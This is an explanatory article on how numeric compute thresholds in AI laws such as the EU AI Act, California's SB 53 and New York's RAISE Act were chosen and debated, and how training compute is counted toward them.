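# How numeric thresholds in AI rules are chosen, contested and revised

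## What a numeric threshold does in an AI rule

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, often use numeric thresholds, which are stated numbers at which a rule's duties begin, end or change. In California, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations has duties that other developers do not, and it has further duties if its revenue exceeded $500 million the year before. California law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. After certain incidents, the company has 15 days to tell the state.

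Thresholds are common in regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The report gives examples from several areas of law. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from record-keeping duties under the US Fair Labor Standards Act. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Thresholds are newer in AI, where most of the early ones were based on the amount of computing used to train a model.

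### Triggers, limits and proxies

A limit is a threshold that nobody may exceed. US law, for example, bans children's products whose accessible parts contain more than 100 parts per million of lead. A trigger imposes duties on anyone who exceeds it but doesn't forbid exceeding it. The compute thresholds in current AI laws are triggers. A company may train as large a model as it likes, and passing the threshold changes only its duties to the public and the authorities.

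California's law SB 53 uses two thresholds, one for computation and one for revenue. According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the developer must additionally write, publish and follow a full safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

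A limit has to be more exact than a trigger, because a limit set too low bans harmless products, while a trigger set too low gives a harmless developer paperwork, a real burden but one it can usually recover from. Lawmakers can therefore defend a rougher figure for a trigger. AI laws also contain limits, mostly on time. For example, a company that first reports an incident on day 16 has broken SB 53. The same law also uses figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define catastrophic risk, and that definition determines which dangers a safety framework has to cover.

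AI rules use training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model, as a measurable proxy for dangerous capability. EU lawmakers acknowledged this in the recitals of the AI Act, the explanatory paragraphs that come before its articles. In the passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they tie systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and they describe training compute as "one of the relevant approximations". The proxy is useful so far as more compute makes a model more capable and more capability makes it more dangerous, but both links are loose. Compute also doesn't measure how a developer distributes a model or how many people come to depend on it.

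Bommasani and colleagues sort the quantities a threshold could use into four groups: facts about the developer, such as headcount; the money or compute used to build the model; properties of the model itself, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities; and the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. Quantities in the last two groups are more closely related to the harm that lawmakers worry about, but they become available later and are harder to measure.

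### Rules, standards and their errors

A legislature could avoid numbers and require the developer of any "dangerous model" to take reasonable care. Lawyers call this a standard, as opposed to a rule, which fixes the answer in advance. "Drive at a safe speed" is a standard, while "100 kilometres an hour" is a rule. Under the standard, drivers learn what was safe only after the event, when a police officer or judge decides. With a rule, drivers know the limit beforehand, the officer needs only a radar gun, and there is little to argue about in court.

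A numeric threshold produces errors in both directions. An alert driver doing 110 on a dry, empty motorway at dawn breaks the law but endangers hardly anyone, so the speed limit is over-inclusive, meaning it covers cases that do not pose the risk. It is also under-inclusive, because it misses dangerous cases such as a driver doing 95 in thick fog. Lowering the limit to 80 would catch more of the reckless drivers in fog, but also more of the careful ones at dawn. No number removes both errors, since speed is only one of the things that make driving dangerous.

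Numeric thresholds for AI models can also cover too much or too little. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary of August 2026, describes over-inclusion as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. Under-inclusion leaves risky systems outside the law, such as a small model that gains much of a large one's ability through distillation, which means training on the larger model's outputs. California's legislators acknowledged this second error in SB 53, whose findings state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may be needed at that point.

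In return, lawmakers mostly get early notice of who is covered and a chance to check. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for it, whereas test results exist only once the model does, and user numbers only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a duty about handling training data is of little use if the developer learns after launch that the duty applied. Compute also has fairly settled methods of measurement, and the firms that run data centres may be able to confirm a developer's figure. An earlier New York policy on AI illustrates why outside confirmation is useful. Under that policy, the regulated companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and compliance was low. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 each year, it must weigh how early a developer can know that it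 is covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Compute is still not a good measure of danger, and Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. They would use it, if at all, as an easy first filter to identify developers who may deserve a closer look.

The EU combines a standard with a numeric rule. Under the standard, set out in *Article 51* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". The rule presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Officials can therefore correct either kind of error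 one model at a time. California, New York and Illinois instead define a "frontier model" by the number alone. A foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities and without exceptions. This gives developers more certainty than the EU's approach but gives the public less protection against a badly set threshold.

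### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training a large model takes so many of them that the total is practical to write only as a power of ten. The figure 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, or ten million billion billion. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the amount by ten, so the American threshold of 10^26 is ten times the European threshold of 10^25.

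In these laws, FLOP measures a total number of operations, like the kilometres on a car's odometer. It is easily confused with FLOPS, which usually means operations per second, a speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, describes the legal unit as a per-second rate, a reading that would make the thresholds meaningless.

For a language model, two facts are enough for a rough estimate. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numerical values inside the model. The other is the number of training tokens, the words and fragments of words in the text that the developer trains it on. The usual formula is:

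training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or another four. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the European threshold. To reach 10^26, the developer would need to multiply the product of parameters and tokens by about ten, for example by training a trillion parameters on the same text, or about 316 billion parameters on 54 trillion tokens.

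A worked example from the EU's guidelines fits the formula. *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press report by PPC Land, describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens and gives the total as 7.5 × 10^22. That equals six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) also let developers estimate compute from the hardware, using the number of chips, how long they ran, and how fast. PPC Land also gives the example of a model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 processors and 6.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 490 trillion operations a second for each chip. At that pace, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks and 10^26 in about eight months. Size alone can mislead, since this model has about a quarter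 of the other model's parameters but used nearly nine times the compute. Neither method settles which activities count as training, and the answer can move a model across a threshold.

### The numbers in late 2026

Four enacted laws supply most of the figures in dispute:

- **European Union:** the AI Act, adopted in 2024 and in force. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and left the 10^25 figure in place.
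- **California:** the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted on 29 September 2025 and in force.
- **New York:** the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
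- **Illinois:** the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed on 6 July 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. Its safety-framework and audit duties start a year later.

Massachusetts and Michigan had bills pending in June 2026, when CSIS finished its comparison. The Center for Data Innovation reported in August that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, also uses the 10^26 threshold.

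| Rule | Compute | Company size | Harm | Reporting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP: presumed systemic risk. More than 10^23: a sign that a model is general-purpose | None | No minimum number of victims; one death can make a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type of harm (voluntary Code of Practice) |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
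| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 (bill) | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage | 15 days; 24 hours if imminent |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (bill) | No FLOP figure; more than $5 million of compute for the model and $100 million for all models over 12 months | None | 100 deaths, or $1 billion in damage | None; the developer decides |

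The 10^23 figure marks the EU's lower tier, where developers mainly have to produce technical documentation and a copyright policy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as the compute typically used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. By the formula above, that dataset would be about 17 trillion tokens.

The reporting periods also start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the reasonable-belief test. Its enacted text sets 72 hours, although CSIS lists Illinois at 15 days.

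The three state laws use the same compute, revenue and harm figures because legislators in New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California's text. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the figures are sound than three independent decisions would be.

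## How the compute numbers were chosen

New York and Illinois took 10^26 from California, but the number is older than any state law. It first had legal force on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues recount in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that State Senator Scott Wiener put the same figure into a California bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature added a condition that the compute must also cost more than $100 million, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53 brought 10^26 back a year later without the cost condition. By then, President Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order, which he did on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

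### The American figures

Biden's order contained three compute figures. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report to the federal government on:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster of computers in a single data centre, on a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

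Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. All three figures applied only until the Secretary defined those conditions.

Biden's order gives no reason for any of its compute numbers. The nearest thing to an explanation is Senate testimony from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In April 2023 RAND's president, Jason Matheny, proposed that companies report training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He offered the figure as an example and did not justify it. Five months later his colleague Jeff Alstott suggested security duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before" (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, 2023). Biden signed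 the order six weeks later.

The two RAND proposals may be closer than they look. Matheny did not define a bit operation. If one calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, his figure equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations. With 8-bit numbers, it equals about 1.3 × 10^26.

The number probably entered the order through RAND staff. In a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter, Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, cited a Politico report that RAND personnel had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section with the compute figures. The letter is hostile to RAND, and much of it accuses RAND of helping to censor social media, but its claim about the drafts rests on Politico's reporting and on Matheny's own acknowledgement that RAND had helped. Alstott's published testimony also contains the same number. None of this shows who chose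 10^26 or which alternatives they rejected.

Outside estimates support Alstott's description. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, so the threshold was about five times higher. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a defence of such rules, found that even in July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The American threshold therefore applied to no model then on the market. It was meant to give the government notice of the next generation, but the notice was short because, by Heim and Koessler's figures, training compute was growing about fourfold a year, fast enough to close a fivefold gap in 14 months.

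The cluster figure is a speed, unlike the other two. Alstott had proposed reporting for clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. Nvidia's H100, then the company's newest AI chip, performs up to about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second, so it takes roughly 50,000 of them to reach 10^20 operations a second, five times Alstott's number. A cluster of that size, running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, would complete 10^26 operations in 29 days. The drafters may have worked backwards from a month-long training run, although the order contains no such calculation.

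The biological figure is a thousandth of the general one, again without a stated reason. One reason may be that specialised biological tools, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so a general threshold would miss them. Heim and Koessler report this ratio but doubt that a compute threshold suits such tools, because there is little evidence on how the tools improve with compute, data quality matters more than compute, and training is cheap enough that the rule would cover many laboratories. According to an outside estimate, one model had crossed the biological threshold by July 2024.

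The word "primarily" in the order also left a gap. A developer could train on every known protein sequence, stay below 10^26 and avoid the lower threshold, as long as biological data made up a minority of the training data. Pistillo and colleagues take this point from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, and add that outsiders would struggle to verify what share of the data was biological.

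### The European figures

EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed his order. Pistillo and colleagues, citing reports by the news site Euractiv, note that a Commission proposal from 20 November might have set the threshold above 10^26. If so, the threshold fell at least tenfold in under three weeks.

The Commission gave its reason for the final figure, 10^25, in published questions and answers. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a critical policy primer from the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models, quotes the explanation. Officials chose a number close to the compute behind the most advanced models to date because the capabilities of models above it were "not yet well enough understood" and could pose systemic risks. Nobody could yet rule out that such models were dangerous, though the Commission had not found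 that they were.

Unlike the American threshold, the European one covered existing models from the start. Heim and Koessler list Inflection-2, whose developer had reported its compute, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, which outside estimates put above the threshold. Officials in Washington and Brussels were thus looking at the same few models, but the Americans set their threshold above them and the Europeans just below.

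The Commission's reason explains why the threshold is near 10^25, but not why it is exactly 10^25. By the estimate above, a threshold of 2 × 10^25 would also have covered GPT-4, while one of 3 × 10^25 would have excluded it. The negotiators probably chose 10^25 because it is a round number.

The origin of the 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models is better documented. The indicator appears in guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, more than a year after the Act. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, traces it to Recital 98 of the Act, which describes general-purpose models as having at least a billion parameters and training on a large amount of data. Commission experts then looked at how much compute such models had used, and PPC Land reports that they drew on eight reference models.

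Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the drafts and shows that the Commission's earlier working paper proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations, a tenth of the later figure of 10^23. At six operations per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^22 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. The recital fixes the number of parameters but describes the dataset only as large, so the choice between the two figures depended on how much text counts as "large".

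The Commission also gave the number less legal weight. In the working paper, a model was presumed to be general-purpose if it passed the compute figure and could generate text or images. The final guidelines treat the figure as an indication. The law firm Freshfields points out that a model for a narrow task such as transcribing speech falls outside the category even above 10^23, and that a versatile model can qualify below it. The figure's match with Biden's biological threshold appears to be a coincidence.

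### The argument for counting compute

Companies had proposed compute thresholds before any government adopted one. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold based on capability "or resources like compute", and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be the best option then available. Heim and Koessler later set out the reasoning in full, and its core comes down to four premises:

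1. More training compute makes a general-purpose model more capable.
2. More capable models pose greater risks of large-scale harm.
3. Developers can measure compute before release, and outsiders can check the figure.
4. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers.

They conclude that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to find the models that deserve attention, and that the choice of safeguards should then depend on tests of each model.

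#### Compute and capability

The evidence that compute improves capability comes from scaling laws, which are patterns researchers find when they train a series of increasingly large models. As compute rises, a model's loss (a measure of its errors in predicting text) falls along a fairly smooth curve, and models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. However, larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and abilities can improve suddenly even when loss falls smoothly.

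In a prominent 2024 critique, Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, called it "shortsighted" to write fixed compute figures into law. She argued that the link between compute and danger is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", a phrase quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). As evidence, the lab's primer describes ways to improve a model without a matching increase in training compute, by removing duplicate text from its data, fine-tuning it on good answers or connecting it to outside tools. The primer also lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

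These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute than they appear. They rank models by parameters, but a developer can use a great deal of compute on a small model by training it on more text. They also compare newer models with older ones, which mainly shows that techniques improve. A regulator needs to know whether the models trained with the most compute at a given time are likely to be the most capable. On that question Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument, because a developer who keeps the same methods and cuts compute will end up with a weaker model.

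Improvements made after the main training run are a harder problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They argue that because the techniques often help large models more than small ones, a small model is unlikely to overtake one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. This argument holds when comparing a model trained with 10^23 operations to one trained with 10^26. It is weaker when choosing between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26, because a 20-fold gain is larger than the tenfold gap between them.

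#### Capability and risk

A more capable model can help a malicious user do more damage, and its failures matter more because more people come to rely on it. Cohere objects that the danger depends heavily on where people use a model, and compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, when the same wattage might be found in a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. One language model might search a historical archive while a similar one summarises hospital patients' notes. The danger also depends on safety training, which is easy to undo. In 2023 notes on Biden's order for the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre observes that anyone with access to a trained model can often remove its safeguards by modifying it for a few hundred dollars. Removing them makes the model much more dangerous but barely changes its compute total.

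Heim and Koessler concede much of this, calling compute a "very crude proxy" because it connects to risk only through three imperfect correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. These imperfections compound. If each correlation were 0.8, for example, and nothing else linked compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is meant only for large-scale dangers that come from the model itself. Bias in hiring software or errors in a clinic call for rules about those uses, and the EU AI Act contains such rules. Copyright duties apply to general-purpose models of any size. Cohere's examples of bias and toxic language are therefore weak objections to the threshold. Scharre's point is a stronger one, because a model without safeguards could contribute to large-scale dangers. Heim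 and Koessler also admit that more capable models make fewer mistakes and can be harder to manipulate, and that nobody has the data to tell whether this outweighs the higher stakes when the models do fail.

#### Measurement

Because compute can be estimated before training, a developer can know in advance that a model will cross a threshold and protect the training run from theft while it is under way. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer might tune a model to score badly on a particular test to escape a rule, but using less compute makes the model less capable.

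Cohere objects that it is unclear which compute to add up. When a system passes each input to one of several specialised parts, or chains several models together, adding the compute for every component may overstate the danger, while counting each component separately may understate it. When a series of developers fine-tune the same open model, there may be no single developer who knows the total compute.

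Heim and Koessler answer that precision matters little while compute grows so fast. When compute grows fourfold a year, a 20 per cent error in the count equals about seven weeks of growth. That is a fair answer for a regulator watching the whole field, but it does not help a developer whose model comes in just below 10^25, because the counting rules decide whether the duties apply.

#### The first filter

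Most of these replies rest on the idea that the threshold only starts an inquiry. Heim and Koessler compare it to the ecological risk assessments of the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carry out a full assessment only if it does. On this view, crude measures should be paired with cheap and reversible duties such as reporting and testing.

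A first filter handles over-inclusion well, because the developer of a harmless model above the line can drop any precautions that evaluation shows to be unnecessary. But it handles under-inclusion badly, because nobody examines the models below the line. Of the enacted laws, only the EU's lets officials add a dangerous model from below the line. A first filter also needs a second stage, which the EU provides through its rebuttal procedure and the state laws lack. However, the state laws mostly require disclosure, and Heim and Koessler think a crude measure can support that kind of duty.

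### What a factor of ten cost in 2024

How far a threshold spares small developers depends on the price of reaching it. In March 2024 Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, converted both figures into dollars. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI developer with an interest in the answer, but he shows his working. He assumed that a developer rents H100 chips at $2 an hour and gets 40 per cent of their maximum speed:

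- 2,000 trillion operations a second × 0.4 = 8 × 10^14 operations a second per chip
- 8 × 10^14 × 3,600 seconds = 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour
- 10^26 ÷ 2.88 × 10^18 ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours
- 34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

Clark then added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brought his estimates to about $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25. With Nvidia's older A100 chips, he estimated $119 million for 10^26 without that allowance. Heim and Koessler used a similar rental price and estimated $70 million and $7 million for the two thresholds. Their figures exclude staff and all computing beyond the main training run, so developing such a model cost more in total.

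Reaching the American threshold cost more than reaching the European one, so it covered only the richest developers. Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French start-up Mistral, then less than a year old, had already passed the European threshold of 10^25 with its Mistral Large model, and he predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than its lawmakers expected.

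The $100 million condition in SB 1047 is almost exactly Clark's estimate of the cost of 10^26 operations, so at 2024 prices the bill's cost and compute conditions would have covered much the same models. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted more and more models above 10^26.

Falling compute prices weaken the premise about small developers. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that rate held, Clark's $104 million run would cost about $42 million in late 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, many more than either threshold covered when officials chose it.

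### From the argument to a number

Heim and Koessler's four premises support using compute as the measure, but they give no reason to prefer 10^25 or 10^26 to any other figure. Heim and Koessler divide the design of such a rule into five decisions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what to measure, at what value the danger begins, and what to require above it. The value at which danger begins is an empirical question, and in 2023 nobody had the evidence to answer it. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight and for the risk of aircraft hitting obstacles near airports, where researchers have tied the measurement directly to harm.

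Officials instead set their thresholds relative to the largest models of the day. Heim and Koessler distinguish three places to set a threshold, as of mid-2024. A threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 would cover only models beyond the frontier, one between 10^25 and 10^26 would also cover the leading existing models, and one between 10^24 and 10^25 would add a margin of safety but would burden many harmless developers.

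Pistillo and colleagues document that people writing in 2023 defended thresholds across this whole range. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wanted a moratorium on training above 10^24. Gillian Hadfield and co-authors wanted a national registry for models slightly beyond GPT-4. The Future Society, a think tank, proposed prohibiting development at 10^26, the threshold at which Biden asked only for reports. Heim and Koessler hold that, other things equal, a stricter duty should come with a higher threshold. Miotti and Wasil combined the strictest duty with the lowest threshold, which makes sense only if the risk is seen as far greater.

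Heim and Koessler argue that a government that chose a threshold of 10^25 in 2024 should have concluded that systems like GPT-4 warranted regulation. One that chose 10^26 should have believed that no existing model had worrying capabilities, even after every improvement developers could add. The Commission's stated reason for choosing 10^25 is close to the first belief, but Biden's order, which used 10^26, does not state the second.

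Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety margin by setting the threshold about ten times lower than their evidence indicates, since later techniques may make a model of a given size more dangerous. Two governments could then agree that danger begins around 10^26 operations and still adopt the American threshold of 10^26 and the European one of 10^25, if only one of them applied the margin. Pistillo and colleagues would also consider a lower threshold for open models, because other people can train them further and the developer cannot recall them.

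In their report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues offer criteria for judging a chosen threshold. They want the measure to be simple, available early and open to outside checks, and they ask policymakers to state the outcome they want and derive the threshold from it. Different aims, such as disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, may require different thresholds. Policymakers should also be able to revise the value, and to replace the measure if it stops working.

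Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations did fairly well by these criteria. He wanted to be notified of models beyond anyone's experience, picked a number that no known model had reached, and let the Secretary of Commerce change both the number and the other technical conditions. California's legislators used the same number for a different purpose, making developers more transparent to the public, and kept the power to change it themselves. The EU wants to cover the most advanced models. In 2023 those were trained with about 10^25 operations or more, and the threshold will keep serving that aim only if the Commission adjusts it as models advance.

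## What counts toward a compute threshold

A threshold of 10^25 operations has no definite meaning until somebody decides which computation counts toward it. In pre-training, a large model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. The developer then fine-tunes it on smaller sets of chosen examples and usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many trial answers and the training software adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer also uses compute for generating artificial training data, for tests, and for runs that it later abandons.

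Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The model is 20 per cent below the European threshold if only pre-training counts, but 10 per cent above it if both stages count.

### The European count

The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" computation. Under Recital 111, this includes the compute for any work that a developer does before release to make the model more capable, whether it is pre-training the model, fine-tuning it or generating artificial data for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generalize this to all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which developers should count. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

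Any compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Compute used to generate synthetic data counts too, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that starts from an existing model or merges several must add the compute that went into those models.

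The European Commission lets developers leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- research that improves the model only through what the staff learn from it, including failed experiments in generating data;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- the training of a larger parent model used in distillation;
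- repeated calculations that save memory.

Discarded work sometimes counts toward the threshold. Rejected samples count because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones, but failed experiments do not. An abandoned pre-training run probably does not count either, although the guidelines do not cover that case. If the developer restarts from a saved copy of the abandoned model, however, the compute used to produce that copy counts.

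This broad count applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the lower 10^23 threshold, developers count only the compute that directly updates parameters, which excludes compute used to generate data.

Developers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent, and they must document their assumptions. An estimate based on the hardware depends partly on the chips' average utilisation (the share of their peak speed that they actually reach), which is easy to misjudge. If the developer in the example assumed 50 per cent utilisation but the chips reached only 40, its estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 should have been 8.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

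The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft from the Commission department that supervises these models, was stricter about approximations than the final guidelines, accepting them automatically only if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent. It was more lenient about timing, and would have required developers to estimate only pre-training compute before they began, because they might not yet know how much the later stages would add. Under the final guidelines, they must estimate the cumulative total in advance. A developer that plans both stages of the example must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of making its estimate, possibly months before the model crosses the threshold. If it decides on the reinforcement learning later, the two weeks run from when it knows that the total will pass 10^25.

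### California's count and a wider proposal

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the total to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The law counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot reduce its total by switching number formats. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

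That definition does not mention synthetic data, discarded runs, distillation or a margin of error. Since "shall include" sets a minimum, a court could count the compute used to generate data toward the total, but a developer could equally argue that generating data is not training. California's legislators left this question open, and the answer could decide whether a model just below 10^26 is covered.

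*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a wider count than either law. It would include all the compute a developer uses to produce the finished system, including on abandoned branches, because a narrow count gives developers an incentive to move work outside it. It would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold does not discourage that work. The Commission has no such exemption and fully counts safety training that updates parameters. The paper would also exempt openly available models and data, since anyone can start from them for free.

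The example model comes out differently under these rules:

| Way of counting | Total | Side of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8 × 10^24 | Below |
| EU cumulative count | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above |
| EU count, if 1.5 × 10^24 of the reinforcement-learning budget went on tests and reward models | 9.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| California's wording | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above (but far below California's own 10^26) |
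| Casper and colleagues, with an abandoned run of 2 × 10^24 added | 1.3 × 10^25 | Above |
| Casper and colleagues, if the base was another developer's open model | 3 × 10^24 | Below |

The last row shows a weakness in the proposal. A model built on someone else's open base is as capable as an identical one built in-house, so a count meant as a proxy for capability should be the same for both, as the EU's is. The proposal's treatment of abandoned work is harder to game, but the EU's better reflects the compute that shaped the model.

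The 30 per cent margin is wider than the gap between the example and the threshold. If the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, a developer that reported 8.5 × 10^24 in good faith would be below the threshold and still within the margin. Under the draft's 5 per cent margin, the lowest allowed estimate would have been about 1.05 × 10^25, still above the threshold. A developer may not pick the low end of the range, because the estimate must reflect its best judgement, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that a slightly low estimate was dishonest.

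A single total also doesn't show how a developer divided its compute between stages. Some proposals for international treaties would limit the later stages separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, one of which would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and post-training (the stages after pre-training) above 10^23. The reinforcement learning in the example would be thirty times the second limit.

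### When another company modifies the model

Many companies build on models that others have trained. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on open search agents, the Thomson models for professional work are based on the open-weight Qwen models, and the legal-AI company Harvey built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. The AI Act does not specify when such a company takes on a model provider's duties.

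The European Commission treats anyone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that fine-tunes the finished example model, which took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, would therefore not normally become a provider if it used up to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. It would then have no obligations under the rules for model providers, although it might have duties for the product it builds.

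Above that amount, the company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. It must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. If the original model had no systemic risk, these narrower duties would be its main ones.

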